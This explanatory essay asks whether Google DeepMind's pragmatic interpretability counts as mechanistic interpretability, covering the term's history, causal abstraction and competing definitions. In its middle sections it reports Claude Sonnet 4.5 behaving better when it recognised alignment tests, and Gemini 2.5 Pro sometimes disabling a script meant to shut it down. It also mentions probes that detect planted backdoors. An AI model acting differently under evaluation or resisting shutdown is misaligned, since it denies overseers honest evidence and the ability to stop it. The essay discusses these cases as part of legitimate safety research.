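# Does pragmatic interpretability count as mechanistic interpretability research?

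## What pragmatic interpretability is and why its status is disputed

Interpretability is research that aims to understand or explain how an AI model behaves and why. Mechanistic interpretability is a field within it that grew up around the idea of working out what the parts of a neural network compute. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Under their new approach, pragmatic interpretability, they would choose problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), measure their progress on concrete tasks, and use whatever method worked, starting with the simplest.

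The team itself addressed whether this is still mechanistic interpretability research, writing "We would say no, it is not". It said it was proposing something broader and that it thought the semantics unimportant. Others classify the work differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes the pragmatic approach as one of several within the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives it a category of its own and defines it partly by contrast with complete reverse-engineering. No agreed definition settles the question, since the community does not yet share a formal account of what a "mechanistic description" is, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

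### The announcement

The team's old goal was ambitious interpretability, a complete or near-complete account of how a network computes its outputs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda recalled that one hope behind this goal was to understand the model so fully that you could say for certain it contained no deception.

Researchers now typically start a project with a story about how the work could help AGI go well. From that story they pick a North Star, the team's name for an intermediate goal that matters for safety but usually can't be studied directly yet because it concerns future models. Then they look for a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that stands in for the North Star. In the team's worked example, the larger aim is to evaluate whether future models are safe, the North Star is to stop models from acting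 differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team says researchers need a different proxy task if success on it would not convince them that they had moved towards the North Star.

Some projects begin with curiosity and no task. The team allows this but aims to limit it to two weeks, after which the researchers should find a task that confirms what they think they have discovered. The task can be as modest as predicting that a particular intervention will have a particular effect. The team first tries prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and a few simple techniques on its internals. It accepts more elaborate methods if the simple ones fail and the elaborate ones demonstrably work.

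The choice of problem also depends on what interpretability researchers do better than other people. Nanda said in his talk that this is a much broader question than whether something is interpretability research, and most of the disagreement over the label starts with it.

The team gave several reasons for the change. Models had become capable enough to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously had to theorise about, so researchers could now test their methods on it. Ambitious interpretability had also disappointed the team, both in its own work and in other people's. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far away, partly because networks seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, and partly because of self-repair, where other components compensate for a disabled one and make the experiment harder to interpret. Most existing techniques also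 struggled with the settings that now matter most, where a large model reasons at length and acts through software tools. The team had learned from its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders how easily researchers can improve their metrics without learning much. It also wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to work that will be useful in the next two to five, in case AGI comes that soon.

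The team called reverse-engineering one bet among several and did not demand that it stop, but argued that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It also claimed that ambitious work, like all other work, should be judged by what it achieves on tasks, and expected this claim to be more controversial.

### The tools

A neural network consists of a very large collection of numbers and some simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes on a given input. Researchers with full access to a model can see all of these numbers, but Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that they have no idea what the numbers mean. White-box methods use the weights and activations, together called the model internals, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

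The basic experiment on internals is the causal intervention: change one internal value, hold everything else fixed, and see what happens to the output. Nanda's example starts from two questions, what sport Michael Jordan plays and what sport Babe Ruth played. Run the model on the Babe Ruth question, but overwrite the activations in one chunk of the network with those from the Michael Jordan question. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the relevant knowledge. Researchers call this activation patching. As Barez and colleagues formalise it, the effect of a component *S* on an input *x* is

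*effect(S) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S overwritten))*

where *f* is the model and *M* is some score of its output, such as how strongly it favours "baseball" over "basketball". A cruder intervention, ablation, knocks the component out, for instance by setting its output to zero. When experiments of this kind pick out a set of connected components that together carry out some behaviour, researchers call the set a circuit.

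A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite probes that predicted whether a backdoor planted in a model would trigger, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But a probe alone shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model might not use.

Researchers can also edit activations by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a direction that changes how the model behaves. An easy way to get one is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that announces a test and one from an ordinary user, and take the difference between the activations.

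A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a set that can number in the millions. Many of the features match something a person can name, so the method can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The combination only approximates the original activations, and people disagree about how much that matters.

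Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and reading it requires no access to the model's internals. A researcher can read it, guess why the model behaved as it did, and test the guess by changing the prompt. The written reasoning is not always an accurate record of what drove the answer. In a study that Nanda took part in and later described, researchers asked models which of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number, then asked again with the elements swapped. Sometimes the two answers contradicted each other, and the reasoning contained a coherent argument for each without mentioning the order of the elements.

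### Induction heads, the model case

The standard example of classic mechanistic work is a study of a small mechanism in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps updating a list of numbers for each one. Its attention heads move information from one token's position to another's.

Suppose the text so far is ABABA. Two attention heads in different layers together predict the next token. At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token, so each B is marked as following an A. At the final A, the second head, which is the induction head proper, attends to the earlier positions marked this way and copies B forward, making the model more likely to output B. The same procedure works whatever A and B are, which is why researchers call it an algorithm rather than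 a memorised table of word pairs.

An earlier paper had worked out this mechanism in tiny two-layer networks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether the same mechanism explains in-context learning in general, which they defined as a model getting better at predicting text as it sees more of it. They tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where nothing learned about real language could help. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised the probability of predicting that token next.

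They then followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers altered the architecture in ways that changed whether and when the heads could form, the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

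Later work has strengthened parts of this account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes zeroing every induction head in models that had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Removing an equal number of other heads at random made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and they found experimentally that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the head.

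This is about as good as mechanistic explanation gets. Researchers can identify the components, say what each contributes, and have a fair idea what will break if they remove them. Olsson and colleagues wrote that their eventual goal was to reverse-engineer frontier language models, with hundreds of layers and billions or trillions of parameters. Nanda was a core contributor to their paper, and his team has now set that goal aside.

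### Three questions in one

Few people would deny that the work on induction heads is mechanistic interpretability research. It examines internals, produces an explanation, and was done to gain knowledge rather than to build a product. Because it has all three features, there is little need to ask which of them qualifies it as mechanistic interpretability. That question matters for pragmatic projects, because many of them have some of these features and lack others.

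Whether a project is *mechanistic* depends on how it engages with the inside of the network. A project that uses a steering vector qualifies if any work with weights and activations counts, but it may well not qualify if the work has to explain the underlying mechanism.

Whether a project is *interpretability* depends on whether it aims at understanding. In the announcement's leading example, researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become good at recognising alignment tests and behaved better during them, which made the tests uninformative. They partly restored the tests' value by subtracting a steering vector built from a single pair of prompts. The work relied on the model's internals, but the Google DeepMind team itself described the key result as an application rather than a piece of understanding. By contrast, the team's own study of Google's Gemini 2.5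 Pro produced an explanation and a causal test of it without examining any activations. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that it saw a conflict between finishing its task and allowing the shutdown, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. After that, the model always complied.

Whether a project is research or application depends on its purpose, which may not be clear from its technique. A probe that flags dangerous requests in a live product could be built the same way as one used to test whether deception is detectable in a model's activations. The team argues that its work is not merely applied, because its tasks stand in for a later goal.

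Critics who say that pragmatic interpretability is not mechanistic interpretability can therefore mean different things. A critic who objects that steering explains nothing would exclude the Claude work but might keep the Gemini study, while one who requires research to use model internals would do the reverse. The team's wider scope includes both studies because it covers work that uses internals as well as work aimed at understanding.

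Whether pragmatic interpretability counts as mechanistic interpretability affects what reviewers ask for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises the pragmatic criterion as judging progress by behaviour on well-chosen proxy tasks rather than by internal metrics. A critical forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that under such a rule, work survives if it beats black-box baselines, whether or not anyone understands more as a result. The answer also affects what newcomers learn, in a field that by Wiblin's count had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. They might start by dissecting small algorithms, or by questioning and probing large models. The link to hiring and funding is mostly inference, but a job advert or grant call for "mechanistic interpretability" will presumably attract different people and exclude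 different projects depending on what its writer takes the term to cover.

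## How "mechanistic" came to have four meanings

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020 to set his research apart from saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer, usually by calculating how much the answer would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Most interpretability research in computer vision then relied on these maps, and many researchers had come to distrust them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, reproduces Olah's account of his motive. A senior colleague at Google had told him on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit", and he wanted a name that would get people like this to take a second look.

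He wanted them to look at circuit analysis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined single neurons and the weights between them, whereas most researchers had looked for a simple explanation of a whole network. One of their examples is a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. They found that the positive weights connecting such a neuron to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer are laid out in the shape of a curve. At each point along it, a smaller curve at a matching angle excites the neuron and one at the opposite angle inhibits it. The researchers then built a curve detector by setting all of its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. A saliency map might show that the rim of a wheel mattered to the answer "car", but not how the network detects a rim.

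The word "mechanistic" appears in the essay's contributions note, which traces the work to Olah's attempts in 2018 to understand how neurons are implemented in terms of their weights.

Olah and his co-authors also thought that people judged interpretability methods too much by whether they were useful and too little by whether they led to true statements. They proposed to study networks the way biologists study organisms, making claims that an experiment could refute. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Pragmatic interpretability partly reverses this preference by putting usefulness first, although the Google DeepMind team also accepts successfully predicting the effect of an intervention as a task.

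### Reverse engineering as a definition

A compiler turns source code, which contains meaningful names, into a binary, a long run of machine instructions without those names. Someone who has only the binary can sometimes work backwards to readable code. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021), which still dealt with vision models, compared a network's weights to compiled instructions. In December of that year, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) used the comparison in what Saphra and Wiegreffe identify as the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. It defined the field as an attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers", much as a programmer might recover source code from a binary.

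Olah set out the parallels in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The weights correspond to the program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the machine's memory, and single neurons or directions to variables. He also used the analogy to restate how his approach differs from saliency maps. Images have so many pixels that nobody could check how a network behaves on every possible image. Saliency maps avoid this problem by considering only the neighbourhood of one image at a time. Reverse engineering avoids it by studying the weights, which are a finite description of what the network does on all inputs, however many weights there are. The drawback is that people shouldn't expect short explanations, and Olah thought the job would be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

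Elhage and colleagues began with much smaller transformers, which had at most two layers and had everything except the attention heads removed. In the one-layer models, they found that each head mostly uses an earlier token and the current token to make certain next tokens more or less likely. They could read tables of these three-token patterns directly off the weights. They compared these models with GPT-3, a large language model that has 96 layers and other components besides attention heads, and said that fully reverse-engineering such models was still a very long way off.

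The 2021 definition describes an attempt, so a project can satisfy it without succeeding. It doesn't specify how much of the computation a researcher has to try to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) sets the goal as understanding all of it, possibly written out as explicitly as pseudocode. The paper also lists a strong motivation towards AI safety among the field's distinguishing features. That is odd in a technical definition, because two people could run the same experiment for different reasons and only one of them would be doing mechanistic interpretability.

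The organisers of the 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, defined the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". They added that researchers often do so by examining weights and activations to find circuits, which leaves room for other methods. In the announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), they invited anything that would bring a principled understanding of model internals closer, even if it wasn't "traditional" work in the field. They did treat some methods as outside the field, but it is hard to see by what rule. Their website cites a paper on steering vectors as an example of mechanistic interpretability techniques at work, yet it lists representation engineering, which also reads and controls a model through its activations,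 as a "non-mechanistic" baseline for the field to beat.

### The four uses

By 2024, even people who agreed in describing mechanistic interpretability as "reverse engineering" could disagree about which research counted. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways researchers were using the term "mechanistic".

In the *narrow technical* use, mechanistic research discovers causal mechanisms inside the network. A causal mechanism here is a function that turns some variables into others in a lawlike way, and the researcher has to find it among the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give induction heads as an example. This use excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and probes that only find a correlation between activations and some property. The researcher doesn't have to account for every weight, because a simpler causal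 model can be enough if it is faithful to the detailed one. Some researchers require more, namely the whole causal path from input to output, a standard that induction heads would not meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes causal explanation one of several formal requirements.

The *broad technical* use covers any research that describes a model's internals. Probing qualifies even without a causal test. Language researchers began using probes in 2016 to find out what linguistic information a network's layers contain, and many found that the lower layers hold information about a word's immediate surroundings. Under this definition, they were doing mechanistic interpretability four years before the term existed. The definition excludes black-box work, including studies that rely on a model's written reasoning. Saphra and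 Wiegreffe suspect that the term was bound to widen from causal mechanisms to internals in general, because reverse-engineering a network requires first inspecting its parts, and the published definitions barely specified which methods were acceptable.

A paper counts in the *narrow cultural* sense if it comes from the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method. To sort papers this way, Saphra and Wiegreffe looked at whether the lead authors had entered the field through that community or the associated AI alignment community, or had close ties to the interpretability researchers around the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language processing research. Their best example is from Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability and credited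 it to a paper known as ROME, which used it to edit facts stored in a language model, but he did not class ROME itself as mechanistic interpretability. The guide describes the field as the study of how to reverse-engineer networks, but distinguishes it from the rest of interpretability by its "culture" and "research taste". In 2024 the language researcher Jacob Andreas wrote on social media that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social networks.

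The *broad cultural* use covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models. It leaves out only work that isn't about interpretation, such as training a model to score higher on a benchmark. Even saliency maps count, although Olah chose the term to exclude them. The community that adopted his term has since returned to related methods, using gradients to estimate which internal components matter. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Lee and Arcuschin Moreno defined the field simply as the study of how neural networks function.

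A study can be mechanistic in one sense but not in another. A causal experiment on a language model by an ACL researcher is mechanistic in both technical senses but not in the narrow cultural one. A purely correlational study by someone from the alignment community is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense but not in the causal technical sense. Olah himself has said that the term has become an umbrella for a variety of things.

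### Two communities study the same models

This mattered mainly because circuit analysis spread from computer vision, where it was a real departure, to natural language processing. Researchers in that field had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally, and they were already studying the geometry of a network's representations, its attention patterns, and the roles of single neurons. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

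Olah and his collaborators turned to language models in 2021, after several of them had moved to Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues wrote that nobody had attempted a project on transformers or language models comparable to the earlier vision work. That claim is defensible if "comparable" means reading algorithms off the weights, but language researchers were already experimenting on the internals of these models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two groups had used activation patching on neural networks in 2020, one of them to study gender bias in language models. This was well before the ROME paper, which Nanda credited with the technique.

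The newcomers brought a different culture more than a different method. Many came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning, because they feared that language models posed an existential risk and hoped that understanding the models would reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing at all because they thought it could speed up dangerous capabilities. Many ACL researchers didn't know this community was growing, and its members may have interpreted the ACL researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

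According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the new community therefore repeated methods and arguments that the older one had already worked through. The clearest case is probing. Soon after probes became popular, critics showed that many lacked proper baselines, and that a poorly designed experiment could make a probe seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Others began checking their probing results with causal interventions, in work from 2018 and 2021. Mechanistic researchers later took up linear probes and sparse autoencoders, and got the same advice to check their findings with interventions.

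Work on single neurons followed a similar course. Language researchers tied individual neurons to sentiment or syntax, and critics then objected that a large model couldn't be reduced to the sum of its parts. Olah and colleagues discussed a version of this problem in 2020, citing a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to separate such mixtures, but language researchers had been trying sparse encodings since at least 2018. Steering vectors also have a precursor in the discovery that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve word analogies. By 2016, critics of that research had warned that some interesting properties of the vectors had nothing to do with how a model later behaved.

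This is fairly strong evidence of duplication, since Saphra and Wiegreffe can usually match a later paper to an earlier one. They also collect public complaints from ACL researchers, including one from Andreas about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaints show that people were annoyed, but not that the later work added nothing. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, so they know it well and have some stake in its getting credit. But they concede several points to the newcomers. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, whereas the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact. When mechanistic researchers attribute a behaviour to an attention head, they back the claim with causal tests more often than their predecessors did. They also took a particular interest in how mechanisms emerge during training,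 although the older community had studied that too.

Funding and student interest then gave more researchers a reason to use the label. Charities concerned with existential risk had put millions into mechanistic interpretability research. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that when he asked people about to start a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. ACL researchers who needed grants and students began to describe their own work as mechanistic, often without changing what they did. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the shared name hides a division between the two communities that still leads people to duplicate work.

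### Casper's case against the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe wanted clearer language. A year earlier, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper had argued in *EIS II* (2023), part of a series on interpretability for engineers, that the words "mechanistic" and "interpretability" should not matter much.

He began with a real failure from 2015, when a Google image-recognition system labelled Black people as gorillas, and imagined two researchers trying to fix it. Alice, a gifted mechanistic researcher, identifies the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it contains very few Black people. He suggests retraining on a more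 representative set, which mostly solves the problem.

Casper concluded that an engineer has no reason to separate interpretability from other ways of learning about a model. He had considered defining an interpretability tool as any method that helps someone predict or describe something new about a system, but decided that he no longer cared about any particular definition. In his view, a circuit that explains a behaviour, an accuracy score, an input that makes the model fail, and a known bias in the data are all the same kind of thing. He judged them by whether they help someone learn what they want to know about a model or do what they want with it. This goes further than the broad cultural use of "mechanistic", which is still limited to interpretability. It also comes close to the Google DeepMind team's later rule of trying the simplest method first.

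He anticipated the reply that mechanistic work deserves special attention because it might detect a model that is secretly waiting to act against its developers. He took that danger seriously, but answered that AI could cause great harm in many ways without deception, and that non-mechanistic methods also help with deception.

The parable is weak support for the argument because Casper made up both the experiment and its outcome. It shows that a simple method can beat a mechanistic one, but not how often that happens, and Casper allowed that Alice's work might still prove useful later. A commenter pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything as a gorilla, which is neither Alice's solution nor Bob's. Another commenter asked what alignment research would *not* count as interpretability on this view, and Casper replied that not much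 of it was different enough. If the word covers most alignment research, students and funders learn little from it.

A third objection is that the comparison may be premature. The commenter said that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their promise, and that people who judged them by a gentler standard turned out to be right. If mechanistic interpretability is at that stage, making it compete with Bob today could lead people to abandon it too early. Casper's principle that different kinds of solution shouldn't be "graded on different curves" mostly rules out a gentler standard, unless the comparison also includes what a method may be able to do later.

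### Why the label needs a stated meaning

In the Google DeepMind team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewriting the prompt stopped the model from disabling its shutdown script. Whether the study counts as mechanistic depends on the meaning of the word. It doesn't count in either technical sense, because its causal test changed only the prompt. It clearly counts in the narrow cultural sense, because the team calls itself a mechanistic interpretability team and its leader wrote one of the community's standard guides. It also counts in the broad cultural sense, because its aim was to explain why a model behaved as it did. An engineer who agrees with Casper would ask only whether the explanation was right and whether it helped.

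So when the team says that pragmatic interpretability is not really mechanistic interpretability, it can't be using "mechanistic" in the narrow cultural sense. Critics who say the same presumably aren't either, since they object to the work and not to the authors' social circle. They still have to choose between the broad and narrow technical senses, because Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the broad one but probably not the narrow one.

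## Definitions that require a causal explanation

Critics who use "mechanistic" in its narrow technical sense need a way to tell whether researchers have found a causal mechanism or only something correlated with one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a probe can read the sum *a + b* from the activations at some location inside it. This doesn't show that the network adds *a* and *b* first and then adds *c*. The later layers may ignore that location while the network computes the total by another route, and the probe would be just as accurate.

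Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. They found something similar in BERT, Google's language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT might do this by first computing how the object of one sentence relates to the object of the other. Probes could read this relation from nearly every location the researchers examined, but when they replaced the activations at those locations, they found only a few where the relation affected the answer.

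### Testing an explanation by swapping values

Their test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple causal model is a faithful account of a complicated one. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. For the adding network, the simple model could have one intermediate variable, *S*:

*S = a + b*

*output = S + c*

A researcher assigns each variable in the simple model to its own set of activations in the network. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if every change to one of its variables has the same effect on the output as the matching change to the activations. The network can have far more connections than the simple model. The activations assigned to *S* may vary with *c*, as long as that variation doesn't affect the rest of the network.

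Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with this same adding network. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. Without intervention, the network outputs 6 on the base. For the source, *S* is 4 + 5 = 9. Putting 9 into the base run of the simple model gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the predicted output is 12.

The researcher then makes the equivalent change in the network by activation patching, copying the activations at the location assigned to *S* from the source run into the base run. Unlike in the Michael Jordan example, she has an exact number to check the output against. The pair counts as a match if

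*network(base, with the activations for S taken from the source) = simple model(base, with S taken from the source)*

One match proves little. Each source number here is 3 larger than the corresponding base number, so the network would also output 12 if the location carried *b + c* instead of *a + b*. Changing the source to (4, 5, 8) separates the two hypotheses:

| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 8) |
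|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| *c* alone | 9 | 11 |
| *a + b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b + c* | 12 | 14 |
| *a + b + c* | 15 | 17 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the share of matches. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later account of the theory, defines interchange intervention accuracy as this share. If 92 of 100 randomly drawn pairs match, for example, the accuracy is 92%.

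That would be good evidence that the network uses something at that location much as the simple model uses *a + b*, and it would be unlikely to happen by chance. If the network ignored the location, the swap would leave the output unchanged, which would match the prediction only when the source and the base had the same *a + b*. With random digits from 0 to 9, that is true of about 7% of source and base pairs. Chance matches are more of a problem in the sentence task, which has only three possible answers, so Geiger and colleagues focused on swaps that should change the answer.

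The 92 matches would not show that the simple model is true of the network in general. Digits from 0 to 9 give a million ordered pairs of inputs, and 92 matches in a random sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of roughly 85% to 96%. The eight failures might be scattered, or they might all involve large values of *a + b*, in which case the network probably handles large sums differently. The researchers also wouldn't know how the network adds *a* to *b*, because they have only tested what it does with the result. They have tested only *S*, and Geiger and colleagues would want to find the location that carries *c* and run the same swaps there before calling the simple model an abstraction of the network.

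A failed swap counts against one particular assignment of variables to activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which the same swap has different effects on the network and on the simple model. The researcher can then try another location, although the best score out of many attempts will tend to overstate the fit. She can also re-express the activations in different coordinates and look for a variable that is spread across many neurons. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the simple model is then, strictly speaking, an abstraction of the transformed network.

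An average accuracy also doesn't show which inputs the explanation covers. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues reported a stricter measure, the largest set of examples in which the swap worked in both directions between every two members. They tested all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly. BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and simple models based on the logic of the task held for a substantial share of the examples. The sets were much smaller for an older type of network that got only 46% right. Geiger and colleagues limited their causal claims to the examples on which the swaps had worked. A causal explanation can therefore be well supported and still cover only some of what a model does.

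### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria

Causal abstraction provides a test for explanations, but it doesn't define a field. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed defining mechanistic interpretability as research that produces model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks. An explanation has to meet all four criteria.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token. People use a larger system, which picks a token from these probabilities, repeats the process, and may call other software. The criterion therefore rules out explaining such a system's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. Of the criteria, this one probably has the weakest argument behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone could give a causal-mechanistic explanation of a whole system,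 and they justify the restriction by how the field happened to develop. They also concede that, because only systems act in the world, an explanation of the model alone may not help much with an agent that uses tools, or with a group of agents.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it" is a causal explanation but not an ontic one, because there is no aether. Their example from machine learning is an explanation of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly learns to generalise. They think this explanation can be seen as non-ontic because it depends on a hypothesised measure of how efficient different circuits are.

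This criterion is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe whether *S* exists in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the problem and adapt a standard argument from the philosophy of science. Suppose an explanation keeps predicting the activations at each layer, and these activations pass three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: they carry information about some property, the network uses this information, and patching in activations from another input can make the network mistake one input for another. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation referred to things that weren't there. In practice, researchers therefore establish that something is real largely by doing more causal tests.

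A causal-mechanistic explanation identifies the relevant parts, how they are organised, and how they interact to produce the effect. This rules out correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks. It also rules out explanations by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and by general law ("the rod expanded because metals expand when heated"). A mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion would describe how its atoms vibrate more vigorously and move further apart. For neural networks, the criterion excludes sorting inputs into clusters and predicting the model's output from a typical member of each cluster. This method may predict the output fairly well, but it doesn't describe how the network produces it.

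Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) explain the last criterion in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*. They call an explanation falsifiable if it yields testable predictions. The claim that a location in the adding network carries *a + b* meets this criterion, but the claim that it "has something to do with addition" does not, because it is compatible with every output in the table above. An explanation that meets the criteria can still be wrong. They cite two studies of networks trained on the same mathematical task, each of which seemed to explain the same model validly, although the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

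On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, a black-box study can be good research without being mechanistic interpretability. They exclude reading a model's chain of thought, for example, only to give the term a clear meaning. They think it could well be useful in practice, or could contribute to mechanistic work.

### The demand for a complete path

The most demanding part of this definition is in the causal-mechanistic criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to give a causal chain from end to end "without any unexplained gaps" and to match the network's intermediate activations at each layer. A table listing the correct total for every input would reproduce the adding network's outputs, but it would fail this requirement because it leaves out the steps in between.

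Asking for a complete path is reasonable because researchers who understand only part of it can't rule out that the network can reach the same output another way, and self-repair makes this a practical worry. Completeness matters even more if the aim is to say for certain that a model contains no deception, since the deception could be in an unexplained part.

The objection is that this standard excludes most of the early work in the field. The work on induction heads doesn't meet it, because Olsson and colleagues did not explain everything else that happens between input and output. The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 doesn't either, because detecting a curve is only one step towards recognising a car. This is especially awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who present their definition as following both lines of work.

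Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a more lenient marking scheme in the companion paper. A method gets full marks on the causal-mechanistic criterion if it produces end-to-end explanations, and a middle mark if it explains part of a network and can contribute to an end-to-end explanation. Sparse autoencoders get the middle mark. Circuit analysis gets full marks, although circuit-search algorithms typically find only approximately optimal circuits. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also write that an explanation is valid only if it meets all four criteria, and it isn't clear whether a middle mark is enough to meet a criterion.

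A researcher can also get a complete path by writing down every calculation that the network performs on a given input. This trace has no gaps and refers only to real weights and activations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it meets all four criteria. But it explains very little, because it is as complicated as the network and doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do on a new input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish valid explanations from good ones, and count simplicity among the most important qualities of a good one.

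"Without any unexplained gaps" can't reasonably mean that nothing is left out, because every simplification leaves something out and only the trace would meet the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to granting this. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a neural network can only be interpreted at a given scale of precision, and they agree that the right scale depends on what the researcher wants to do. Steering a model, for example, may require less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe.

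### When an incomplete explanation is still mechanistic

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) starts from the definition of a mechanism in philosophy of science, which is a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain some phenomenon. Induction heads fit this definition quite well. The entities are two attention heads and the information they move, and the activities are attending and copying. They are organised so that the first head marks the positions the second attends to. A list of the heads that matter for a task would not be enough to describe a mechanism, because it leaves out what the heads do and how they are connected.

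Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. One scientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step in a larger process, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that no level of explanation is the only mechanistic one. Each offers partial insight, and which matters most depends largely on the researchers' goals.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead think that each network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to uncover. This disagreement probably matters less for deciding which research counts as mechanistic, since both sides want evidence that the parts play a causal role.

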